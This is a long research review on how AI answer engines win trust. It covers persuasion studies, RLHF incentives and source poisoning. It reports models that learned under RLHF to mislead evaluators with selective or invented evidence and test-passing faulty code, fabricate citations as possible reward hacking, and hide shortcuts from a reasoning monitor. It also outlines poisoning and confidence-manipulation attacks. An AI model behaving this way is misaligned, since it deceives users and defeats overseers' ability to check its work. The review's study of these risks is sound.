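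### Formatting, displayed reasoning and voice

None of these experiments varied headings, lists or tables. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue that structured responses, citations and assertive phrasing mimic experts and can make a model seem more authoritative. This is plausible, but their paper is a review and doesn't test the claim.

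Rathi and colleagues cite a suggestion that people who compare answers for post-training prefer the more certain ones. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a finding that reward models, which rate answers during post-training, often give confident answers higher scores whether or not they are correct. Both claims concern which answer is rated higher, not whether someone who sees only one answer will believe it or act on it. Likewise, a rater might choose a neatly formatted answer just because it is easier to read.

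Some systems display the model's reasoning steps. The closest evidence on how this affects readers comes from the Theta experiment, where ordinary explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Displayed reasoning might have a different effect, since it can be much longer and may include false starts that make readers cautious. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes the main risk as unjustified confidence, because an explanation can be readable and persuasive without reflecting how the model reached its answer.

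The evidence on human-like voice is mixed. Rathi and colleagues cite earlier work that found more reliance on systems with human-like qualities. In their paper on hedging, Kim and colleagues describe an experiment in which reliance on a bot called ShapeBot depended on whether it called itself "I" or "ShapeBot" and on whether it said it "thinks" or "knows". But in their own experiment, first-person hedges made people rely on the search engine less and didn't make it seem more human. They suggest that the first person may strengthen whatever message it carries, in which case "I'm certain" could increase reliance, but they didn't test such a phrase.

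### Changing the confidence but not the answer

The simplest way to change how sure an answer sounds is to instruct the model. Steyvers and colleagues did this with answers they had fixed in advance, and readers' confidence changed accordingly. An attacker who can insert an instruction into the model's input could try the same thing, but usually wouldn't have the researchers' control over the whole prompt.

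Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, made small changes to questions, such as typos and synonyms, to lower the numerical confidence that models stated. Two of their methods lowered it by about 6 and 8 points on average, and by about 18 points on the questions where they worked. The changes often altered the answers too. Most of the tests used GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, which are now old. Lowering confidence could help an attacker cast doubt on a true answer, but it wouldn't make a false one more convincing.

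In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) manipulated the internal confidence scores of models that answer questions about images. They altered the images very slightly and required the answer to stay the same. Typical discrimination scores fell from between 0.72 and 0.83 to 0.09 or lower when the attacker knew which answers were correct, and to between 0.26 and 0.46 when the attacker didn't. A score below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to get higher confidence than right ones. The attack requires full access to the model's internals. Readers don't normally see the confidence scores, so the attack would directly affect systems that use them to decide which answers to show. Someone who can tamper with a model's training can also manipulate its confidence. In *Uncertainty is Fragile* (2024), a hidden trigger planted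 during training made a model much less certain without changing its answer.

Source poisoning, by contrast, changes the answer and can leave the model's confidence high. In *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026), planted content reduced one model's accuracy at choosing actions from 95% to 37%, but its average confidence was still 83%. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) found that misleading documents inflated models' confidence even when they made up only part of what the system retrieved. A model that is well calibrated on clean pages may therefore be poorly calibrated on poisoned ones. Matching an answer's wording to the model's internal confidence helped readers in the simulation by Steyvers and colleagues, but it could make a poisoned answer sound more certain.

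## How dense factual claims persuade, true or false

The experiments by Steyvers and colleagues couldn't show whether readers were responding to the length of an explanation or to the factual claims in it. Research on AI persuasion suggests they were responding to the claims. Models change people's minds most when they make many specific, checkable statements, and false statements seem to work about as well as true ones.

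Most of this research uses chatbots told to persuade people, which isn't an answer engine's normal job. The research is still relevant because exact dates and figures are trust cues, and a model can produce them in any quantity.

### Training, prompting and claim density

The largest study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Each model argued for a position the researchers had assigned. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after. The effect is the difference in final agreement between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

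| What the researchers changed | Effect without it (points) | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Told the model to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Chose the most persuasive replies, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Chose the most persuasive replies, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Gave the model information about the person | 8.5 | 0.4 |
| Used ten times more computing power in training (predicted) | 10.6 | 1.6 |

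The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the person saw the one with the highest score. The researchers report in the abstract that persuasion training made models up to 51% more persuasive, but the average gain for the open models was about a third. A second method, training models to imitate successful conversations, had no clear effect on persuasion.

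Choosing replies raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to about 9. That was about as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a persuader doesn't need access to the largest models.

Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight instructions for making a model persuasive, and the one to use facts and evidence worked best, ahead of others such as storytelling. Appealing to the person's moral values worked less well than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Conversations with more checkable claims also tended to be more persuasive. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of attitude change. The researchers estimate that the number of claims explains 44% of the variation in effects across all the conditions they tested.

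The researchers used AI to check 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them accurate. Accuracy fell when models packed in more information. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, and 62% were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. People therefore received roughly 16 accurate claims and 10 inaccurate ones per conversation when the model was told to use facts, compared with fewer than 8 accurate and about 2 inaccurate under other instructions.

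The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instruction shifted opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination. They also made more claims per conversation (22.5, compared with an average of 5.6), and a larger share of those claims were inaccurate (30%, compared with 16%).

More persuasive models aren't always less accurate, though. Imitation training made the open models' claims more accurate without making them less persuasive, and among open models with the same post-training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Two professional fact-checkers largely agreed with the AI's accuracy ratings (a correlation of 0.84), but Hackenburg and colleagues had them check messages from only one version of GPT-4o, so comparisons of accuracy between models are less certain.

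### Whether the false claims do any work

The researchers randomly assigned people to models, instructions and types of training, so the first four rows of the table show causal effects. The last row is weaker evidence because models of different sizes also differ in other ways. The number of claims changed as a result of the other choices and was not itself assigned. An instruction to use evidence may also change a model's tone or choice of arguments. Across instructions, the correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.77, but with an uncertainty range of 0.09 to 0.99.

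Hackenburg and colleagues think the inaccurate claims were more likely a by-product of persuasion than a cause of it. One piece of their evidence is that telling a large Llama model to use fabricated information didn't make it more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, or one extra in every 40 claims.

The second is that conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the total number of claims was held constant. If the total is fixed, each extra false claim replaces a true one, so the result means that false claims don't persuade better than true ones, not that they have no effect.

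Later work suggests that accurate and inaccurate claims are about equally persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that the two had similar associations with attitude change. People also had little sense of when they were hearing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with how strongly people felt that the persuader had "lied or made things up".

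### Limiting the AI to human speed

That 2026 study mainly compared AI with skilled human persuaders in text conversations about UK policy. AI shifted opinions by 8.2 points more than ordinary people did, 5.9 more than professional canvassers and 4.6 more than elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and could earn bonuses for doing well. Coaching them with the AI that had beaten them made no significant difference.

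The AI averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, to the level of the coached debaters, and its claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation.

The researchers assigned people to the limited or unlimited AI at random, so the limits did cause the drop. But they changed length, speed and the number of claims together, and the experiment can't separate these. Other evidence favours the claims:

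- The number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion than the number of words.
- When the AI was limited, ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much people had learned fell by about 12 points out of 100. Ratings of how enjoyable it was to talk to fell by only about 6.
- The AI used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, so a more forceful tone can't explain its advantage. It also hedged less, but adjusting for both didn't reduce the advantage.

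The researchers suggest three reasons why more claims might be more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person, or people might take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. The number itself is a trust cue only in the last case, and the data don't distinguish between the three explanations.

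### Permission to invent evidence

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested invented evidence more directly. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned each person to a model that argued for or against it. In most of the experiments, the model was allowed to lie. Standard GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against. About 23% of its claims were false when it argued for a theory, and 4.5% when it argued against one. People nevertheless rated the arguments for the theories as stronger and said they had learned more from them.

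In another experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. It was still about as good at lowering belief, but raised it by only 4.6 points. Some of this drop came from the 15% of conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory. When it did, the effect was still 36% smaller than before. The researchers recruited participants for the two experiments separately, so this comparison isn't randomised.

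This seems to conflict with the finding that accuracy makes little difference, especially since the number of relevant claims per conversation barely changed (12.6 and 12.0). The difference in topics may explain it. Someone arguing about a political issue can usually find true evidence for either side, so inventing more adds little. But 91% of the conspiracy theories were rated false, and a model that has to defend one truthfully will soon run short of good evidence. If that's right, permission to invent evidence helps most when the conclusion is false.

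A model can also mislead without inventing much. Even in the most accurate quarter of conversations, GPT-4o raised belief in the theories by 11.5 points without the accuracy instruction and 5.1 points with it. It did this by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context, which a reader might miss when checking each claim separately.

The researchers also tested newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, and 41% of its claims were false. Grok 4 raised belief by 20.9 points with 82% of its claims false, and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1 points with 89% false. Of these three, the model with the smallest share of false claims was the most persuasive, but three models are too few to establish a pattern. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory even when told to support it, and belief fell by 14 points.

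### Assistants that are always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments to test whether people learn to ignore an assistant that keeps misleading them. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often people then switched to its answer.

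| Experiment | Told the right answers? | Assistant had always been right | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 (AI assistants only) | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

People in the third experiment could tell the always-wrong assistant from the helpful one only when they got feedback. Without feedback, they followed the always-wrong assistant more often, but this difference could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't show that they preferred bad advice.

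Feedback also made some people easier to mislead. On the fifth question of the third experiment, both assistants argued against an answer that the participant had confidently got right. Feedback reduced the share of people who gave in to the always-wrong assistant from 48% to 21%. But it raised the share who gave in to the previously helpful one from 38% to 67%, because people had learned that this assistant was reliable. The same could happen with an answer engine that is usually right and then retrieves a poisoned page.

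People in the first experiment rated the always-wrong assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but 61% still took its advice on the last question. Here again, people relied on the assistant more than their trust ratings would suggest. Jones and colleagues point out that users rarely get the immediate, certainly correct feedback that participants had.

Much of the persuasion came from the assistants' explanations. In the third experiment, a message that only stated which answer was correct changed 17% of answers, compared with 42% for conversations. The assistants made false statements in 94% of the conversations in which they argued for a wrong answer.

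### When the truth has an advantage

True claims are sometimes more persuasive than false ones. When Jones and colleagues combined their experiments, AI assistants persuaded people 81% of the time when arguing for the right answer and 71% when arguing for the wrong one. The estimated gap grew with people's initial confidence, from 1 percentage point for those who were 50% confident in their original answer to about 17 points for those who were 90% confident. People usually ask an AI about things they don't already know, so this protection is weakest when they need it most. Confidence wasn't a very good guide to accuracy either, since 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

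Costello and colleagues found other advantages for the truth. Arguments against a conspiracy theory were more likely to change someone's mind completely. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard them changed their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments in favour. People were also more careful about what they would post than about what they believed. After hearing arguments against a theory, the proportion willing to post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points. Arguments for a theory didn't significantly raise that proportion with any of the models. And when a second conversation corrected the false claims, belief fell below its starting level. That correction came straight away and addressed each false claim, though, and someone who reads a misleading answer online is unlikely to get one like it.

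### How far the effects carry over

A shift of about 10 points out of 100 is modest, and most of it fades. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the comparison with experts, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later. The participants were also paid, and the conversations in that study typically lasted 14 minutes, far longer than most people spend on a search result.

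Some participants in the 2025 study read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation, and this was the closest the study came to testing an ordinary AI answer. The message shifted opinions by 6.1 points when GPT-4o wrote it and 6.9 when GPT-4.5 did, about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. People who aren't paid to read an answer would probably read it less closely and be less affected.

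But political opinions may be harder to change than beliefs about facts. In the first two experiments by Jones and colleagues, the assistant changed most people's answers to questions they were unsure about. The researchers suggest this was partly because people had little emotional investment in the questions and no money at stake. People have similarly little at stake in many of the questions they ask an answer engine.

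## How training rewards answers that look reliable

In the persuasion experiments, researchers deliberately built a reward model to pick out convincing replies. Ordinary post-training can favour convincing answers without anyone intending it, because the people who compare answers see the same trust cues as other readers and have little time to check them. There is good evidence that these people prefer longer answers and answers with more citations. It is much less clear whether their preferences cause models to invent sources.

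### From a comparison to a reward

A base model is a model that has only learned to predict text. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the base model learns to imitate example answers. Many developers then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which turns people's preferences into a score and trains the model to write answers that score higher.

RLHF begins with a rater, who reads a question and two answers and picks the better one. Developers collect many of these choices and use them to train a reward model, which reads a question and an answer and gives the answer a score, $r$. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

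$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

An answer's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two scores. Answers with equal scores each win half the time, an answer with a one-point lead wins 73% of the time, and one with a two-point lead wins 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the recorded choices as likely as possible. So if raters choose the answer with citations in 73% of otherwise equal pairs, the reward model learns to give citations about one extra point, whatever the raters' reasons were.

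Next, the language model itself (the "policy") writes answers to new questions, and the reward model scores them. The training software adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely, then repeats the process many times. People read few of these answers. (A common variant, direct preference optimization, trains the policy on the recorded choices without a separate reward model.)

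In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) separate three measures of an answer: whether it is correct, whether a person with limited time approves of it, and how the reward model scores it. Training directly raises only the reward model's score. If hurried raters miss subtle errors, the reward model inherits that weakness, and the model being trained can score higher by exploiting it.

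### When inventing a citation pays

Suppose an invented citation gains one point if nobody checks it and loses four if someone does, compared with leaving the citation out. If raters check a share $p$ of citations and always recognise a fake, the average gain from inventing one is

$$(1 - p) \times 1 - p \times 4 = 1 - 5p.$$

Inventing a citation therefore gains points on average whenever raters check fewer than 20% of citations. At 10%, which is about how often participants looked at a web address in the experiment by Ding and colleagues, an invented citation gains half a point on average. Paid raters may check more often than that. Raters who check 30% of citations but recognise only half of the fakes they check catch 15% of all fakes, so inventing citations still gains points. At a checking rate of 5%, the penalty would have to exceed 19 points for an invented citation to lose points on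 average.

The incentive to invent a citation is strongest on questions where the model has no real source to cite. When the model can easily produce a real citation, inventing one has no advantage, because the real one earns the same reward without the risk of detection.

Pairwise comparisons also make it hard to penalize an answer severely, because an answer loses only one vote whether it is slightly worse than the other or much worse. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the one-point gain and four-point loss mean that an answer with a fake citation beats an otherwise equal answer 73% of the time when nobody checks the citation and 2% of the time when someone does. The reward model has no information about which citations the raters checked, so it learns from the checked and unchecked comparisons together. Answers with fake citations win more than half of these comparisons until raters check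 about 32% of them.

### What voters reward

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses 12,652 votes on 13 models, collected in the spring of 2025 on a public website where people put a question to two anonymous answer engines and vote for the better answer. It adds features of the answers, such as length, to a Bradley–Terry model to estimate how each was related to winning.

| Feature of the answer | Coefficient |
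|---|---|
| Length, all questions | 0.334 |
| Length, factual lookups only | 0.156 |
| Number of citations | 0.209 |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.29 |
| Citations irrelevant to the claim | 0.27 |
| Citations that contradict the claim | Not significant |

A coefficient of 0.209 means that an answer one unit ahead on the study's normalised scale would win about 55% of votes against an otherwise equal answer. An answer one unit ahead on length would win about 58%.

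Voters' preferences were similarly associated with supporting and irrelevant citations, which is the most worrying result for anyone who plans to train on such votes. This result rests on only about 800 conversations, which an AI system labelled. The "irrelevant" group also included loosely related sources and claims that went slightly beyond the cited page, and voters might reasonably have found some of those useful. Miroyan and colleagues call their analysis purely correlational, since answers with more citations may be better in other ways.

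The number of citations may affect these votes more than it affects readers' trust in ordinary use. Ding and colleagues found almost no difference in trust between one citation and five, but their participants saw one answer at a time. Someone who sees two answers side by side can easily notice which has more links. If that difference sways votes, a reward model trained on comparisons could push a model to add far more citations than it needs to reassure an ordinary reader.

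Citing Wikipedia was associated with slightly fewer wins (−0.071), while citing technology sites, community blogs and social media was associated with slightly more, so voters didn't simply favour well-known sources. After reading some of the losing answers, Miroyan and colleagues suggested that Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or too old for a question about recent events.

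There is less evidence on formatting. Miroyan and colleagues also compared two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with and without search, on a general chatbot leaderboard. Voters leaned towards the version without search for tasks such as editing text. Its headings and lists may have helped, but the difference could be due to chance. Some evidence on length comes from training itself. Wen and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which a model trained against a reward model built from Stack Exchange votes learned to write long answers of lower quality.

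### Learning to convince evaluators

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF can make a model more convincing without making it correct more often. In one task, a small Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers, who had access to the story, had three minutes per question to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, a model wrote a program and ten students had ten minutes to test it.

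| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Rise in wrong outputs accepted (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model from general chatbot votes | 9.4 | 23.5 |
| Story questions, reward model made for the task | 6.0 | 24.1 |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 | 18.3 |

The outputs barely became more correct in any of the three. After RLHF, the story model supported wrong answers with selective or made-up evidence. The programming model wrote faulty programs that passed the tests its evaluators came up with, which were usually few and simple.

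*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) re-ran the automated part of one story experiment with the original code. The pattern was the same, with the reward rising and accuracy falling slightly. But the reward model never saw the story, and the model being trained saw such a short piece of it that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. After training, it gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. A model can't learn to answer correctly under these conditions, so it can only raise its reward by making its answers more convincing.

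Chandna and colleagues then supplied the full stories, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They conclude that the missing text entirely explains the original result. However, when they removed the text again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, but the reward no longer rose at its expense. So either the newer model or the reasoning step must also have mattered. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or re-run the other two experiments, and they doubt that shortened inputs explain most of the programming result.

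Wen and colleagues replied in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that many developers shorten inputs and that real evaluators don't have time to check long documents. The second point applies well to citations, because a rater who never opens a link is in much the same position as a reward model that never sees the story. The original experiments are therefore poor evidence that RLHF normally misleads people, but they illustrate what can happen when the scorer lacks the evidence. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general risk, and say training on user feedback has already caused such behaviour in real products.

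### Invented citations before and after post-training

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for reward hacking in citations. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure stands for. An invented citation fits this description if the score rewards answers for looking sourced.

The study used 900 questions, divided equally among US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. In each field, 100 questions concerned well-known sources, 100 concerned real but obscure ones, and 100 concerned works that don't exist, so any citation for them had to be wrong. Naboulsi tested 12 versions of openly available models on these questions. The models were Tülu 3 in two sizes and OLMo 2, each saved at four stages: the base model, after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training, and the final release. They had no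 search tool, so they had to cite from memory.

Each model answered every question under four prompts. One was neutral, one asked for at least two citations, one said that admitting uncertainty was better than a wrong citation, and one asked for a long answer without mentioning sources. Naboulsi checked the 40,840 citations against databases and used an AI judge with web search for those the databases couldn't confirm. An answer counted as fabricated if it contained at least one invented citation.

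For questions about obscure sources, the estimated share of fabricated answers rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in final releases. The increase was also large for the other kinds of question. But base models have a low rate because they rarely cite anything. Only 5.3% of answers from the OLMo 2 base model contained a citation, compared with 76.3% of those from its final release.

The timing of the increase makes it hard to blame preferences. Most of it had already appeared after supervised fine-tuning, when the models were only imitating examples, and the last stage added nothing to the rate after preference training. (The examples could still carry earlier preferences, for instance if developers chose them for looking well sourced.)

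The clearest result came from changing only the prompt:

| Models | Neutral prompt | Asked for citations | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 |
| Post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 |

The two changes differ by 47.8 points, which is the study's interaction effect. The difference fell to 41.5 points when Naboulsi added three more models. One of these, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, behaved like a post-trained model, and its fabrication rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7%. The increase in post-trained models therefore holds in general, but base models don't always invent less when asked for sources.

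Asking for citations may produce longer answers, which have more room for mistakes, but length alone couldn't explain the increase in fabrication. With the long-answer prompt, post-trained models fabricated in about 45% of answers, 28.4 percentage points less often than when asked for citations. The gap was only 12.6 points under the original checking procedure, which wrongly accepted some citations as real before Naboulsi corrected it, but length alone couldn't explain that smaller gap either.

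The number of citations explains more of the interaction, because an answer with more citations is more likely to include a fake one. In the 15-model analysis, adjusting for the number of citations reduced the interaction's odds ratio from 6.75 to 2.28.

### Why the answer is "possibly, but not proven"

Before collecting any data, Naboulsi registered a more specific prediction. If reward was behind the fabrication, then fabrication should rise most steeply on questions about obscure sources, where a real citation exists but the model is unlikely to remember it. The results did not support this. With 12 models, the extra increase on these questions was small and could easily be due to chance, though the study had only a 73% probability of detecting an effect of the expected size. With 15 models, that probability was 83%, and the estimated increase was slightly smaller on these questions than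 on others.

This counts against the idea that models invent sources selectively, when doing so earns the most reward. But a reward model that always gives extra points for citations could still train a model to cite on every kind of question, whether or not it has a real source to cite.

Naboulsi also tested whether a simple scorer would encourage that habit. The scorer measured only surface features: how many citations an answer had, whether their format was correct, and whether the author and journal names looked plausible. It preferred answers from the final version of OLMo 2 to those from the base model 86% of the time. When both answers had the same number of citations, the preference fell to 52%, and almost all of those pairs were ties. The scorer was rewarding the number of citations, so the experiment doesn't show that realistic-looking fakes sway AI judges or that any developer's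 reward model works this way.

Instruction-following could also explain the main result. Post-training teaches models to do what users ask, so a model that is asked for two citations and can't look anything up may invent them to comply, even if its training never rewarded invented citations. The long-answer prompt rules out length as the whole explanation, but it doesn't rule out compliance, so Naboulsi concludes that fake citations are "possibly, but not proven" a form of reward hacking. A researcher could settle this by training two copies of the same model with rewards that differ only in whether they check that citations exist. If the unchecked copy invented more citations, the reward would be the cause.

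The exact percentages are also uncertain. In a sample that Naboulsi labelled by hand, the checking process caught 78% of the invented citations. Partway through, the AI judge began to call citations invented more readily, for unknown reasons, although tests showed no sign that this distorted the comparison between training stages.

If an answer engine accepts only links to pages it has fetched, a model could still gain points by citing real pages that don't support its claims. Search Arena's voters rewarded such citations almost as much as supporting ones.

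### Rewarding guesses and rewarding calibration

Tests with an answer key can also reward answers that only look reliable. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models keep making things up because most tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 20% sure of an answer gains 0.2 points on average by guessing, so it never scores better by saying "I don't know". If the test instead deducted four points for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the average score only when the model was more than 80% sure. The same calculation applies to the invented citation.

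Guessing is only part of the explanation for false answers. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) argued that a model that predicts text well will produce some falsehoods even under ideal conditions. The later paper accepts that errors begin this way and explains why they survive post-training. Kalai and colleagues want the best-known benchmarks to score uncertain answers differently. They think adding separate tests for made-up claims won't be enough, because the existing benchmarks dominate the leaderboards and developers would still gain from models that guess on them.

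A penalty for wrong answers teaches a model when to answer, but not how sure to sound. To reward calibration directly, a developer can have the model state its confidence, $c$, and score that number against the outcome, $y$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

$$\text{reward} = 1 - (c - y)^2$$

A model scores highest on average under this rule when its stated confidence equals its true chance of being right. If that chance is 70%, the model averages 0.79 by stating 70% confidence and 0.70 by claiming certainty.

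Other rules can encourage exaggeration. In their programming task, Wen and colleagues paid evaluators $9 for a correct judgement made with full confidence and $1 for a wrong one. With 75% confidence, the payments were $4 and $2, and an answer of "unsure" always earned $2. An evaluator with no idea whether a program worked would therefore expect $5 for claiming certainty, $3 for 75% confidence and $2 for admitting doubt. The researchers wanted to discourage noncommittal answers, and they warn readers not to treat the stated confidence as true probabilities.

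Models may have some internal information that calibration training can use. In the smaller Tülu 3 model, a simple classifier that read the model's internal activity distinguished invented citations from real ones with a discrimination score of 0.89, although Naboulsi warns that this doesn't show the model knows which are fake. But the squared-error rule needs an answer key, which many everyday questions lack. It also covers only stated confidence, so a model could still learn from raters to add citations that look good.

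Penalties can also teach a model to hide a behaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty on the model's written reasoning cut mentions of shortcuts by 61%, while signs that it was taking them rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, according to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

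## How planted pages are chosen as sources

An attacker who can't influence a model's training can still influence what the model reads. Source poisoning works only if an answer engine indexes the planted page, matches it to someone's question and ranks it high enough for the model to read. The model then has to accept the page's claim over those on other pages and, if the attacker wants a visible link, cite it. Indexing, matching and ranking seem to be the hard stages, since a model that has read a planted page often accepts its false claim, even if no other page makes it.

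### The retrieval and generation conditions

The formal treatment of source poisoning goes back to Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*. Their attacker picks a question and a false answer to it, such as Tim Cook as the head of OpenAI. The attacker can add a few texts to the database that a RAG system searches, but can't read the rest of the database or query the model. Each planted text has to meet two conditions:

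- The retrieval condition: the system must retrieve the text for that question. It typically converts the question and every text into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and retrieves the few texts most similar to the question.
- The generation condition: the model must give the false answer when the planted text is the only thing it has to read.

If the system never gives the false answer without the planted text, the chance of success is

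$$P(\text{false answer}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{false answer} \mid \text{retrieved}).$$

The two conditions can conflict, because a text that only repeated the question would match it perfectly but contain no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore wrote each text in two parts, one to match the question and one to supply the false answer. In one test they added five such texts per question to a database of about 2.7 million, and the system gave the false answer to 97% of the questions.

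In that test, the planted texts were already in the database and the system searched for the question as the user had worded it, but an attacker on the open web can't count on either condition.

### Publishing and indexing

The attacker controls what a page says and, within limits, where it appears. Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines*, call the difficulty of publishing with a given kind of publisher the content-injection barrier. They sort publishers into three levels:

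- Low: sites where users or owners publish freely, such as Reddit, X and personal blogs.
- Medium: news media and companies, which have editorial processes but may also have biases or interests.
- High: universities and government bodies, which require authors to be neutral and are difficult to manipulate.

It is easy to post a page on a site that accepts content from almost anyone, but the provider decides whether to index it. There is little direct evidence on how often planted pages fail to get indexed, because most experiments start after that step. Posting on a large platform probably helps, since engines already draw on its pages.

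### Matching the question

Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, collected 90 days of answers to questions about US home internet and business software. They then sent the home internet questions to ChatGPT's model again through its programming interface, which also reports the model's searches and the pages they return. The searches had returned all 22,315 page addresses that the model cited. A page that the searches miss therefore has essentially no chance of being cited.

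An attacker can write a page to match a question but doesn't control what the AI searches for to answer it. ChatGPT turned each question into about four queries, which kept only 43% of the question's words and often added the year or a brand name. Between two runs on the same day, the queries overlapped by 2.7% and the cited pages by 15%. A page written for the exact wording of a question could therefore be found when one person asks it but not when another does.

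Matching by meaning makes the attacker's job somewhat easier, because a page doesn't need to contain the query's exact words. Chen and Koudas compared pages on the same website and found that those whose title or best paragraph closely matched the questions got more citations (about 14% more for titles and 16% more for paragraphs, per standard deviation of similarity). The features that marketers recommend, such as FAQ blocks and author boxes, had no significant benefit in this comparison. They seemed to help only when the researchers compared different websites, because widely cited websites use them more.

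All the page features together explained 2.8% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations between pages of the same website. How often ChatGPT's searches retrieved a page, and how often they ranked it near the top, explained 32%. These are correlations from tests of a small version of ChatGPT's model on commercial questions.

Ordinary search rankings are also a poor guide for the attacker. Of the pages ChatGPT retrieved, 97% were missing from Google's top 50 results for the same queries. Xu and colleagues found a much smaller gap for AI Overviews, but they counted websites rather than pages. ChatGPT's gap is also smaller when websites are compared, since about half of its pages came from websites that appeared in Google's top 50.

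### Surviving the ranking

ChatGPT consulted 26 pages per question on average and cited three. It cited 44% of the pages it ranked first but only 3.5% of those ranked 11th to 20th, so an attacker has a strong reason to raise a page's rank.

The methods for getting planted pages chosen as sources come from generative engine optimization (GEO), the practice of shaping web content so that answer engines retrieve, cite or recommend it. *GEO* (2023) introduced the idea and reported that adding citations, quotations and statistics could raise a source's visibility by up to 40%. Human readers respond to the same cues. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a critical survey, rejects the 40% figure as a general claim because it is the highest relative gain on one measure in one set-up. The original experiments also changed pages that the system had already retrieved, so they couldn't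 show whether a rewritten page would still be retrieved.

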